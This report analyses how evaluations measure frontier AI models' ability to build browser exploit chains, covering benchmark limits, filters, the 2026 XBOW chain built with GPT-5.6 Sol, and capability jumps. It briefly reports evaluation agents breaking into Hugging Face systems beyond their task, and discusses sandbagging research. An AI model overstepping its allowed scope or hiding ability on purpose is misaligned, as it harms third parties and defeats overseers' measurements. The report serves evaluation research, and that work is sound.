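ExploitBench limits runs by turns rather than hours, and Lee and Brumley argue that its limit of 300 did not cause the public models' failures. Those models got stuck with widely varying numbers of turns left, whereas most failed runs would have used all their turns if the limit had been the cause. This is good evidence that the public models needed more than a few extra turns. It is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, whose successful runs took an average of 206 turns to get past the V8 sandbox, with a standard deviation of 67. That average and spread are close enough to the limit that some of its other runs probably ended too soon.

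A turn limit can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further for security work. Sol did better on ExploitBench at 300 turns, but the gap narrowed at 600. OpenAI notes that the Cyber model tends to reason for longer, so a tight limit may lower the score of a more thorough model.

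More compute does not help on every task. McFadyen and colleagues found that it brought almost no gain on a set of medical questions, and that nearly doubling an already large budget added less than half a percentage point on one set of software tasks. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, as it can in exploit development.

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) argues that groups should soon expect their hacking capacity to depend on how many tokens they can process rather than how many hackers they employ. In his experiments, GPT-5.2 built exploits in all six test scenarios. If he is right, a test with a small token budget is weak evidence of what a well-funded attacker could do, however carefully the evaluators chose the tasks.

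### Refusals

A refusal to write an exploit can come from filters that the developer places around the model or from the model's own training.

Filters can completely hide a model's ability to exploit bugs. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with OpenAI's filters off, and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 bugs as intended. When they turned the default filters back on, the filters stopped the model before it used any tools in 88.2% of cases. In the rest, it did some initial exploration but made no progress towards an exploit. An evaluator who looked only at the score would have concluded that GPT-5.5 could not exploit any of the bugs.

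Refusals by the models themselves mattered much less in ExploitGym. With the filters off, GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the 898 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23. GPT-5.4 exploited 54 bugs, about 6% of the tasks it did not refuse. If it had succeeded at the same rate on the 36 it refused, it would have exploited about two more.

OpenAI found far more refusals when it asked models directly for help with advanced attacks. The requests included developing exploit chains, bypassing authentication and gaining extra privileges on a machine. The table shows how many each model completed.

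| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, normal safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, filters removed for approved defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to Sol, so nearly all of its remaining refusals came from training. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to refuse less and to write better exploits. The gap between 2.0% and 95.0% is therefore mostly due to refusals, although the Cyber model's extra skill may account for some of it.

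Yet Sol, with its filters removed, beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench's standard setting, even though it refused 98% of requests in another test. Refusals evidently depend on how a task is presented. A model may be more likely to refuse a request for a tool that steals browser cookies than a request to exploit a known bug in an isolated test environment. Evaluators therefore cannot use a refusal rate from one test to correct the score on another.

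Refusals do protect against people who cannot get around them, but as a safeguard they cannot support an inability argument.

Giving up early can have the same effect as a refusal. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped after deciding that a bug was not exploitable. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on each task and exploited 7 bugs, while the older Opus 4.6 spent 67 minutes and exploited 15. Some of Opus 4.7's decisions to stop were surely correct, since many of the bugs may be impossible to exploit. In ExploitBench's coached runs, where models were told to keep going, Opus 4.7 built primitives for no more bugs than it did without coaching.

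### Faulty tests

Sometimes a model completes the task but the test records a failure. CyberSecEval 2's second set of challenges required models to crash a program by corrupting its memory, but memory corruption does not always cause a crash. When Glazunov and Brand added a tool that stops a program at its first memory error, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 16% to 32% with the same prompt and a single attempt. The debugger and other tools then raised its single-attempt score only to 36%.

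The same challenges also had a fault that inflated models' scores. Many of the programs contained a simple check that a model could fail on purpose to cause a crash, without corrupting any memory. When Glazunov and Brand removed this check, GPT-4 Turbo's best score, with tools and 20 attempts, fell from 76% to 55%.

Pass rates do not reveal faults like these, so evaluators have to read what the models did. AISI reviewed 6,390 records of its own tests in 2025. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists refusals and faults in tool use among the problems it found. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* says that each record can run to dozens of pages, which makes it hard to check every failure by hand.

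### Too few attempts

ExploitBench measures how often a model fails at a task it is capable of. When a model built a primitive inside the V8 sandbox in at least one of its three attempts, about 60–80% of its attempts succeeded, so a tester who made only one attempt would have recorded a false failure 20–40% of the time. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 bugs, with a median of two successes in three attempts per bug.

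The real rate of false failures is probably higher, because these figures leave out bugs that a model could have exploited but happened to miss all three times.

Luck cannot explain failure on a whole set of bugs. If Mythos Preview had a one-in-three chance of failing on each of its 18 bugs, independently, its chance of failing on all of them in one attempt each would be about 1 in 400 million. Failing on one bug is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks Mythos Preview's ability, but failing on 41 is very strong evidence, unless the failures share a cause such as a filter.

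How a tester divides the budget also matters. Glazunov and Brand recommended several separate attempts because 2024 models rarely considered more than one idea per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget this way now helps least on tasks where the model works in a lasting environment, such as a computer with files and programs. Exploit development is one such task. A test made up of many short attempts may have suited older models but may now understate what newer ones can do.

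### Ability that only training brings out

If better prompts and more time don't bring out an ability, a tester can train the model further on the task. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Because they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of the hidden ability further training recovered without it.

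Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a single good demonstration usually recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. When the researchers had only poor demonstrations but could tell good answers from bad, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, still recovered most of the ability in many cases. It became less reliable as the demonstrations got worse.

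*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result with a larger model. Training on one correct demonstration of the task restored full performance every time, while prompting did not reliably do so. Demonstrations from other tasks did not help. A model may also underperform deliberately, and abilities it hides on its own may be harder to recover than those researchers have hidden artificially.

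Good demonstrations of browser exploits are scarce. Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every bug in ExploitGym because exploits are so hard to write. A tester may therefore have no demonstration of the step where the model fails. Reinforcement learning is still an option without demonstrations, because exploits are easy to check, but the model must sometimes succeed or earn partial credit.

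A better score after training does not prove that the ability was there before. In Taylor and colleagues' study, training sometimes improved models that had not hidden any ability. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym after further training, but OpenAI may have taught it new skills, brought out existing ones or stopped it from refusing. The difference matters little for an open-weight model, because an attacker could carry out the same training.

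### Which gaps could hide a full chain?

A gap in the test can hide a model's ability to complete a full chain only if it affects the step where the model gets stuck. In ExploitBench, coaching helped GPT-5.5 build primitives for about 70% more bugs but did not help it escape the V8 sandbox. Coaching therefore raises the model's score substantially while leaving its chance of completing a chain almost unchanged.

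Poor tools are also unlikely to hide a model's exploit capability in a modern test, since ExploitBench and ExploitGym already supply the basic ones. More specialised software might still help, and an attacker could combine improvements that researchers have mostly tested one at a time. No published experiment has given a public model coaching, its vendor's tools, ten times as many turns and training on exploits at the same time.

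Filters could completely hide a full chain, since they cut GPT-5.5's exploits from 120 to none. They are also the easiest cause of failure to spot, because the test record shows that the model never started.

Too little compute is harder to rule out as a cause of failure, because a full chain takes much longer than the tasks in these tests. Dolan-Gavitt's estimate of six to nine months for a team of four is 3,800 to 5,800 hours of work, about 200 to 300 times as long as The Last Ones. AISI finds that the number of tokens a task needs grows with the time a person would take, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1. If that held for a chain, it would need about 1 to 9 billion tokens, at least 20 times the largest budget in the CTF tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed. This estimate is crude, since AISI has no data on tasks that long and a model may find some parts much easier than people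 do. But it suggests that a model given 50 million tokens could fail at a chain because it ran out of them early in the work.

Whether a larger budget would help depends on the model. Opus 4.6 stopped improving so early on ExploitGym that its failures there probably reflect its ability. A failure is much weaker evidence of inability when the model is still improving, as Mythos Preview was. An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by plotting successes against compute, which takes more testing than producing a single score but far less than attempting a full chain.

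A small gain in score can still matter to an attacker. With Codex, GPT-5.5 went from 0 to 1 complete exploit out of 41. Lee and Brumley reasonably call that gain small, but a chain needs only one working V8 exploit. An attacker could use this one as the first part of a chain against targets that had not yet installed the fix for that bug, but would still need to escape the renderer sandbox.

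## Did the 2026 rule-out of GPT-5.6 Sol hold?

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI published a system card ruling out Critical cyber capability for GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 7, XBOW completed a full chain against Chrome using agents that ran on Sol. OpenAI's conclusion still holds as a claim about what Sol can do without people directing it. A reader could easily take it to also cover what a skilled person can do with Sol, but OpenAI didn't make that broader claim, and it would be wrong.

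### What OpenAI tested

VulnLMP, the test behind the rule-out, gave Sol the chance to build a full chain instead of using an easier task as a proxy. OpenAI supplied a scaffold for pursuing many lines of investigation at once over long periods, along with the source code of widely used, hardened software. Sol had to pick the parts of the code worth attacking, write its own tools, discard misleading crashes and try to turn the best bugs into exploits. In a post previewing the model, OpenAI names Chromium and Firefox as targets.

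OpenAI counted a crash only as a lead. To get credit for more, Sol had to produce reproducible evidence, and a separate verifier had to confirm the effect.

Sol sustained investigations for days, reduced crashing inputs to their essentials and explained what caused the crashes. In the best runs, it built primitives that let it read or change a hardened target's memory, or interfere with which instructions the target ran next. One primitive came from a bug that GPT-5.5 had managed to use only to cause a crash. But Sol produced no full chain, and no working exploit of critical severity against any target in its standard configuration.

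OpenAI attributes this mainly to poor "exploit development judgement", its term for Sol's trouble with choosing leads, turning crashes into primitives and ruling out dead ends. A person can tell a model in one sentence which lead to follow or which bug to drop, but turning a crash into a primitive is mostly technical work, and a person who did it for the model would be writing part of the exploit.

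OpenAI worded its conclusion narrowly. It wrote in the card that Sol did not "independently" produce a full chain, and in the preview post it added "under the conditions tested". One of those conditions is unclear, because OpenAI describes Sol's campaigns as "supervised and redirected over time" without explaining whether people or software redirected them. If people did, Sol failed even with some human help, and VulnLMP was not purely a test of what Sol could do alone.

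### How XBOW built its chain

XBOW began on Sunday, August 2, and finished that Friday. Dolan-Gavitt describes five parallel campaigns: a broad search for vulnerabilities, one for each of the three technical stages, and one for joining the parts. No agent was responsible for producing the whole exploit. The agents searched source code, tested ideas, built demonstrations of bugs and developed the stages. XBOW's researchers chose targets, gave the agents context, challenged their results, redirected searches and decided which parts to join.

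The finished chain used three bugs that Google had not known about. The first gave control of the memory inside V8's reserved region, the second allowed one write outside that region, and the third led to code running outside the renderer sandbox. In XBOW's demonstration, a web page opened the Windows calculator.

XBOW estimated from its archived logs that the six days of AI use cost about $40,000, less than a sixth of the $250,000 Google paid for the chain.

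The six-day figure excludes a lot of preparation. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), XBOW set itself the challenge in January, and its first full chain took two months. The second attempt could draw on what the team had learned from the first, so it's hard to tell how much of the speed-up came from Sol.

Planning also mattered. One version of the chain relied on a bug that Google turned out to already know about, which put the award at risk. XBOW had prepared backups and swapped in another part. A real attacker might not have needed the swap, because a bug that Google knows about works just as well until users install the fix.

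XBOW sells automated security testing, so the chain is good advertising for it. The result is still hard to doubt, because Google confirmed the three bugs, fixed them and paid its top reward. But the six days, the cost and the division of work between people and AI are details from XBOW that the payment doesn't confirm.

### What the chain refutes

XBOW's chain does not show that Sol can build one alone, because people made decisions throughout. Sol's failure in VulnLMP is still the more direct evidence on that question.

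The chain does show that Sol could contribute to every technical stage. Agents running Sol worked on the entry through V8, the escape from the V8 sandbox and the escape from the renderer sandbox, and each effort ended in a working part. It is less clear how finished their work was. Dolan-Gavitt writes that the agents developed exploit stages, while The Hacker News credits them with the first drafts of the exploit. If XBOW's researchers rewrote those drafts heavily, Sol may have contributed to every stage without completing all of them.

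In its preview post, OpenAI described Sol as better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out end-to-end attacks. That comparison leaves out helping people to attack. XBOW reported the bugs it found to Google, but an attacker could have organised the same work.

A security team had already built a Chrome exploit chain with AI before OpenAI published the card. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes the team's chain of five vulnerabilities, which led from V8 to Chrome's GPU process, where graphics are handled. The team found the first bug in March 2026, started on the chain in April and had a reliable exploit by the first week of June. It used Gemini, Claude and Codex for most of the work and collected $117,000 from Google. A human-directed chain was therefore not new in August, but XBOW's took six days, compared with three months of part-time work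 for Calif's.

Outside browsers, Sol has needed less direction. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports on a test in which the security company Searchlight Cyber gave the model the source code of WordPress, the website software. The company asked Sol to find a way to run code on the server without a login, using at most four agents and working for at least six hours. Sol found a flaw in how WordPress handled database queries and escalated it to full code execution. This took just over ten hours and cost about $25.

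The WordPress exploit did not have to get past anything like Chrome's two sandboxes, and one success is far from the "many" hardened systems in the definition of Critical. But Sol chose a lead in a large codebase and developed it into a working exploit, so any lack of judgement it showed in VulnLMP does not extend to every target.

### How much of the missing judgement did people supply?

XBOW's researchers supplied much of what OpenAI had found missing. They chose the targets and redirected the searches, in effect deciding which leads deserved a large effort. They also challenged the agents' results, which would have helped weed out bugs that looked dangerous but weren't. The agents did most of the work on the remaining item on OpenAI's list, turning bugs into primitives. If this account is right, the two results are consistent because Sol had most of the technical skill in July but needed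 someone to direct it.

A little expert direction can greatly raise the chance of completing an exploit chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chain depends on five decisions and that a model alone gets each one right half of the time. It would get all five right about 3% of the time. If an expert raised the rate to 90% per decision without writing any code, the chance of getting all five right would rise to about 59%.

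Those decisions drew on unusual expertise. In its press release, published in Chinese by 蕃新聞 as *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), XBOW attributes the chain to Sol combined with its own decades of experience in offensive security, and says that one researcher built the chain with the agents. Dolan-Gavitt's technical account refers to "researchers", so colleagues may have helped with some decisions. Whether one expert or several made them, an amateur with $40,000 should not expect the same result.

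XBOW's logs could provide better evidence. An evaluator could count how often a person stepped in to choose between leads, how often to correct a mistake, and how often to supply a technical idea the agents didn't have. The evaluator could then give Sol the information the person had at each choice and see what it would have chosen. If it usually made the same choice, VulnLMP would look like a poor measure of Sol's judgement.

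Training might also supply some of the missing judgement. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber for the kind of work that Sol struggled with. But its better score on ExploitGym doesn't show that it is better at choosing leads, because ExploitGym assigns the bug.

### A Chrome exploit with Claude Opus, and a second one with Sol

Two experiments by Mohan Pedhapati, chief technical officer of the security company Hacktron, show how the need for human direction can change between models. Pedhapati describes the first in Hacktron's *I let Claude Opus to write me a Chrome exploit* and the second, about three months later, in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*. Neither exploit escaped the renderer sandbox, so neither experiment produced a full chain in the sense used here.

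| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra |
| Target | Chrome 138, the outdated version inside the chat app Discord | Chrome 149 |
| Bugs | Known and already patched | Known and already patched |
| V8 sandbox | On | On |
| Renderer sandbox | Absent from Discord's main window | No escape among the exploit's steps |
| Human help | About 20 hours | "Limited nudges" |
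| Duration | One week | Three days |
| Tokens | 2.33 billion | 2.10 billion |
| Cost of AI use | $2,283 | $1,597 |

In the second experiment, the exploit opened the calculator from inside the renderer. A sandboxed renderer normally can't start another program, so the sandbox was presumably off.

Pedhapati guided Opus 4.6 by stopping sessions that were making no progress, recognising when the model was repeating itself and steering it towards better targets. He did no debugging and did not explain how V8 works. When Opus chose its own bugs, it tried 27 approaches across 22 sessions, and all failed. Pedhapati then chose a bug he thought was workable, and Opus built a primitive from it after struggling for a day. He also chose the second bug, a publicly documented V8 sandbox bypass.

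At one point Opus opened the calculator by switching on a setting that gave web content access to the rest of the computer, which required no exploit. A careless tester might have counted this as success. Opus also guessed at memory layouts when it could have checked them, and forgot what it had already tried.

In ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 had exploited only 2 of 185 V8 bugs, even with the V8 sandbox turned off. With 20 hours of direction and a known bypass, it completed an exploit with the sandbox on. Someone who knew only the ExploitGym score would probably have expected less. But Pedhapati removed much of the difficulty by choosing a suitable pair of bugs for an outdated browser, so the result doesn't show that ExploitGym understated what Opus could do alone.

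Sol Ultra needed much less help. It passed about 70% of the work to 74 sub-agents, some of which had to develop entire primitives. The main agent decided which lines of work to pursue and rejected incorrect results, much as XBOW's researchers did. Pedhapati found that it usually abandoned a bad idea at the right time and returned to another.

That seems to conflict with the poor judgement OpenAI had reported, but Pedhapati's task was easier. He told the model to study V8's security fixes, so it started with bugs that were real and that V8's developers considered security problems. In VulnLMP, Sol had to work out for itself whether a bug was real and whether it was a security problem.

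Sol's results also depended on its settings. Pedhapati gave the same task to Sol Medium, which learned where parts of the process were in memory but never gained the ability to read and write outside the V8 sandbox. He stopped it after about 430 million tokens because it kept returning to approaches that had already failed. Someone who tested only Sol Medium would have recorded a failure, even though Sol can do the task. Sol Ultra used about five times as many tokens and relied heavily on sub-agents, so the comparison can't separate the effect of extra compute from that of better organisation.

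The two experiments are not a controlled comparison of Opus and Sol either, because the targets and bugs differed and Pedhapati had practice by the second attempt. Hacktron also sells security services and works with OpenAI. Even so, the drop from 20 hours of help to a few nudges is large, and the second target was a much newer version of Chrome.

### Was the test too narrow?

VulnLMP was much closer to the real task than any CTF challenge. It used real targets and long runs, and it let the model choose which leads to pursue. OpenAI based its inference on Sol's failure to build a full chain there, yet a full chain built with Sol existed 29 days after the card appeared. If failure on the task itself doesn't rule out a different result under other conditions, failure on a CTF challenge is even weaker evidence against full-chain capability.

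Spending is one condition that may have differed. OpenAI describes VulnLMP's use of compute as high but gives no figure, so outsiders can't compare it with XBOW's $40,000. At the average price per token Pedhapati paid, $40,000 would buy roughly 50 billion tokens, about 1,000 times the largest budget in AISI's CTF tests and several times even the highest rough estimate for a whole chain based on AISI's data. The token count is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the price per token varies with how much text a model rereads and XBOW also paid for backup routes.

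Chance may also explain the different results. XBOW needed to succeed only once, against one browser. Dolan-Gavitt's team might have failed if it had started a month later, with a different set of undiscovered bugs. Sol might have succeeded in VulnLMP with a few more runs. OpenAI does not give the number of runs, so it is impossible to put an upper limit on Sol's success rate.

XBOW's exploit got past the V8 sandbox without breaking the sandbox's own rules, because Chrome's image code, which lies outside V8, trusted data that an attacker could change. Narrower tests would have missed this route. ExploitBench, for example, runs V8 without the rest of Chrome's renderer, so no model could have used the route there. A model that never escapes the V8 sandbox in ExploitBench might therefore still escape it in Chrome.

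A test can also miss what a model does outside the assigned task. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in cybersecurity evaluations of a frontier model broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had intended this. Benchmarks such as ExploitGym give no credit for unassigned attacks, so a low score alone does not mean that a model has low ability.

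### Was the definition of Critical too narrow?

XBOW's chain would not make Sol Critical even if the company's account is entirely accurate, because XBOW attacked only one system and people intervened throughout.

It makes sense to treat autonomy as a separate danger because the need for an expert limits how many attackers can benefit. Few people can direct a browser exploit as well as Dolan-Gavitt, and each can run only a limited number of projects. If a model needed no direction, anyone with access could run a hundred copies of it at once.

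It does much less to limit governments and companies that sell exploits, because they already employ such experts. If Dolan-Gavitt worked 16 hours a day for six days, he spent 96 hours on the awarded chain, which is between 1/60 and 1/40 of his estimate for a team working without language models. This excludes the earlier months of preparation, but an attacker would have to do that only once. An expert who could keep up this pace would finish about 30 chains in half a year, the time a team of four used to need for one, if suitable bugs did not run out.

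OpenAI's framework covers help to human attackers under its High rating, which Sol already had. But GPT-5.3-Codex received the same rating months earlier, after passing much easier tests, so the rating does not distinguish a model that helps with routine hacking from one that lets a single expert build a Chrome exploit chain in a week.

The requirement that a Critical model develop exploits "without human intervention" is also hard to apply. Searchlight Cyber set a goal and two limits, Pedhapati gave a few nudges, and XBOW's researchers redirected searches throughout the week. OpenAI would have to decide how much guidance counts as intervention before it could say which of these projects were autonomous. It could avoid the problem by measuring how many hours of expert work a model still requires. A fall from thousands of hours to fewer than a hundred would then count as a major change, even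 though some expert work remained.

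## How suddenly can a missing capability appear?

Twice in 2026, a developer reported that its best model fell short at exploit development, and within two months had a newer model that built full chains. The old results still held for the old models but no longer showed what AI could do. How long such a result stays useful depends on how quickly a new model can gain the missing ability.

### From Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

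In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In a test on the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. On April 7, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had produced 181. In 29 more attempts, it gained register control, which let it set values the processor was using, but it did not run its own code.

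*Section 3*, a web copy of the cybersecurity chapter of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, describes the test, which gives the model five attempts at each of 50 crash categories, or 250 in all. Mythos Preview therefore succeeded in 72% of its attempts. If Opus 4.6 made about as many attempts, it succeeded in less than 1%.

None of the 181 exploits was a full chain. The test imitated the Firefox process that handles web content, without the sandbox around it or the browser's other outer defences. The total also doesn't show how many different bugs Mythos Preview exploited. If a few bugs were much easier to exploit than the rest, many of its successes may have come from recognising those few.

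The same post describes a much harder exploit, in which Mythos Preview joined four browser vulnerabilities and escaped both the renderer and operating system sandboxes. Carlini and colleagues credit the model with writing the exploit but give few details, because the browsers' makers had not yet fixed the bugs. Anthropic staff worked with the model on some other browser exploits after it had built the first primitives, so it is unclear how independently it built this one.

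Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute this ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer who checked for dangerous skills only in models trained for security work would have had no reason to check this one.

### From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra

OpenAI ruled out Critical capability for Sol on July 9. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out that capability for Astra, a model still in development. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests.

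OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, rates Astra Critical, the first time the company has given a model that rating. The evidence included Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench. Because Astra might have remembered those older bugs, OpenAI also tested it on a new set of 20 high-severity V8 bugs disclosed between June and August. Astra achieved arbitrary code execution on this set much more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit chain.

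In expert-led assessments, Astra built a full chain that ran commands on the computer when a browser opened a web page. In a separate attack on an operating system, it combined several bugs to go from an ordinary user account to full administrative control. OpenAI does not report that Astra joined the two attacks into a full chain to the kernel.

Some of the difference between Sol's failure in VulnLMP and Astra's full chain may come from the people involved, which weakens the chain as evidence of a jump in capability. OpenAI does not explain what the experts did, and Sol had also contributed to a full chain when XBOW's experts directed it.

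Tests that gave both models the same tasks are a better guide. Irregular ran Sol and Astra on the same version of FrontierCyber, its test on real products. Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and Astra solved 86. On long, multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. These gains are large, but Sol already scored well above zero on both tests.

In Irregular's tests, Astra exploited a browser's JavaScript engine with the browser's sandbox turned off, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In OpenAI's own assessment, the same model produced a full exploit chain. Irregular's negative result was therefore a poor guide to the most Astra could do, even when the result was new.

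### A network that Sol never broke into

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports an even sharper contrast on a different kind of target, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, but Sol never succeeded. The institute had disabled all three models' cyber safeguards.

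Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with a twelfth run lost to a technical fault, and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. It lists several limits. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold, and nobody was defending the network. AISI also notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

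Zero Energy tests attacks on networks, where a model can move from machine to machine through weak settings or poorly protected accounts without escaping a browser's sandbox. This result therefore provides little direct evidence about full chains, but it shows how fast a model can go from complete failure to complete success on a long attack.

A shorter time limit could have changed those results. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break in, at a cost of $429. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, it would have recorded at least 6 of the 11 as failures. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168.

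AISI spent five months building the network, and both Astra models broke into it the first time it was used for testing. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected it to withstand attacks for much longer. Even a test's designers may badly misjudge how long models will keep failing it.

### Five chains from an unreleased model

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published on October 27, describes five attack chains built with an unreleased internal research model. It covers Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. Only the Chrome attack is a full chain in this report's sense. That attack used four bugs to get from a web page to code running outside the sandbox on a Mac with an ordinary copy of Chrome.

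The other four reached different ends:

- The Safari attack let one website read data from others where the user was logged in.
- The Android attack copied data from a locked phone that the attacker was holding.
- The Windows attack crashed a server over the network.
- The Linux attack gave full control of a server over the network, without a login, if the server accepted a particular kind of connection.

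The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the work needed only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement". Anthropic does not say what people did at each step, so outsiders cannot tell whether those people ever chose between leads, as XBOW's researchers had. Apple and Google have credited Anthropic and Claude for specific fixes, which confirms that the bugs were real but does not show how independently the model worked.

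The publication date may also be misleading. In April, Carlini and colleagues listed three similar attacks without giving details: one that let a website read another's data, one that bypassed a phone's lock screen, and one that crashed an operating system remotely. Microsoft fixed the Windows bug in April and Apple fixed the Safari bug in June. If the three attacks listed in April are among those Anthropic revealed in October, more than half of what it revealed was already months old.

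### Were these real discontinuities?

Comparing two models cannot show whether an ability appeared all at once or grew quickly between them. How the test counts success also matters, and an older dispute about language models centers on this issue.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected tasks, including three-digit arithmetic, on which models scored close to chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. The results of smaller models did not show at what size this would happen. This would make a dangerous ability hard to predict from earlier failures.

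Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharp rise often comes from how answers are scored. If an answer has L parts, the model gets each part right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts, then the score is roughly p^L. Steady improvement in p can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. For a ten-part answer, raising p from 50% to 70% to 90% raises the score from 0.1% to 3% to 35%.

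When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic to give credit for nearly correct answers, performance improved much more smoothly with model size. Using more test questions, they also found that even small models did slightly better than chance. They did not claim that models can never gain an ability suddenly. Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual progress.

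The two sides were partly answering different questions. An all-or-nothing score is the better measure of present danger because an attacker needs a complete exploit. Predicting what the next model can do requires the partial score. The 2026 jumps also differ from the cases in the dispute, because developers seldom publish model sizes and successive models differ in more than size.

An exploit has many parts, so scoring probably exaggerated the jump in the Firefox test, but it cannot explain the whole jump. Suppose an exploit takes 20 equally hard, independent steps. To go from succeeding in 0.8% of attempts to 72%, a model would have to raise its success rate on each step from about 79% to 98%. Its error rate per step would fall from about 21% to 1.6%, a thirteenfold improvement between one model and the next.

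Other tests of the two Claude models support this explanation. The jump was larger on tests that required more of an exploit:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known bugs (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% | 1.2 times |
| Less severe crashes in open-source software | About 250–275 | 595 | 2.2–2.4 times |
| Exploiting an assigned bug with defences off (ExploitGym) | 15 | 157 | 10 times |
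| Exploiting Firefox's JavaScript engine | 2 | 181 | 90 times |

The last figure is uncertain because Opus 4.6 had only two successes. If it made 250 attempts, its true success rate could have been as high as about 3%, which would make the increase only about 25-fold.

The amount of money that models could steal in a simulation grew without a break in the trend. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. This fit a trend in which the total had doubled every 0.7 months since Claude Opus 4.5. But with so few contracts, one or two valuable ones can dominate the total, so the smooth trend may be partly luck.

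AISI's measurements suggest that progress sped up. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, models would have been able to complete tasks about a third longer by April. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that projection. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI counts their results among the largest jumps it has seen since it began tracking these abilities in 2023.

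The most likely explanation is that the underlying skills improved unusually fast and all-or-nothing scoring made the change look even more sudden. No published evidence shows that any of these abilities appeared from nothing. Opus 4.6 had already written two exploits, and Sol had built primitives against hardened software.

### Would partial measures have given a warning?

In ExploitBench, Cheng and colleagues found that only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress on primitives inside the V8 sandbox. Opus 4.6 came out in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to turn such primitives into arbitrary code execution on a large share of the bugs. Carlini and colleagues report register control in the Firefox test only for Mythos Preview, so that result can't show how suddenly that ability appeared.

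Similar signs appeared before Astra. GPT-5.5 had produced only a crash from one bug, and Sol later built a primitive from the same bug. An evaluator who tracked primitives could have seen that OpenAI's models were getting closer to complete exploits.

Success with human help was another sign. Carlini and colleagues mention that an outside company got Opus 4.6 to exploit a serious flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers, but only with human guidance. Mythos Preview found and exploited the same flaw alone. Calif's team finished its Chrome chain with AI help by early June, about three months before OpenAI announced Astra's. When a model can do the technical work under human direction, its successor may need only better judgement.

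One reason to doubt such warnings is that ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out in May, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues write that no public exploit benchmark had been hard enough to capture the model's abilities. The early rise in primitives is visible now, but no public scoreboard showed it in March.

Anthropic had an internal test with partial credit, but it gave very little warning of what Mythos Preview could do. The test ran models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached grade 3 only once, which would have been easy to dismiss as luck, and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached grade 5, complete control of what the program runs next, on ten separate targets.

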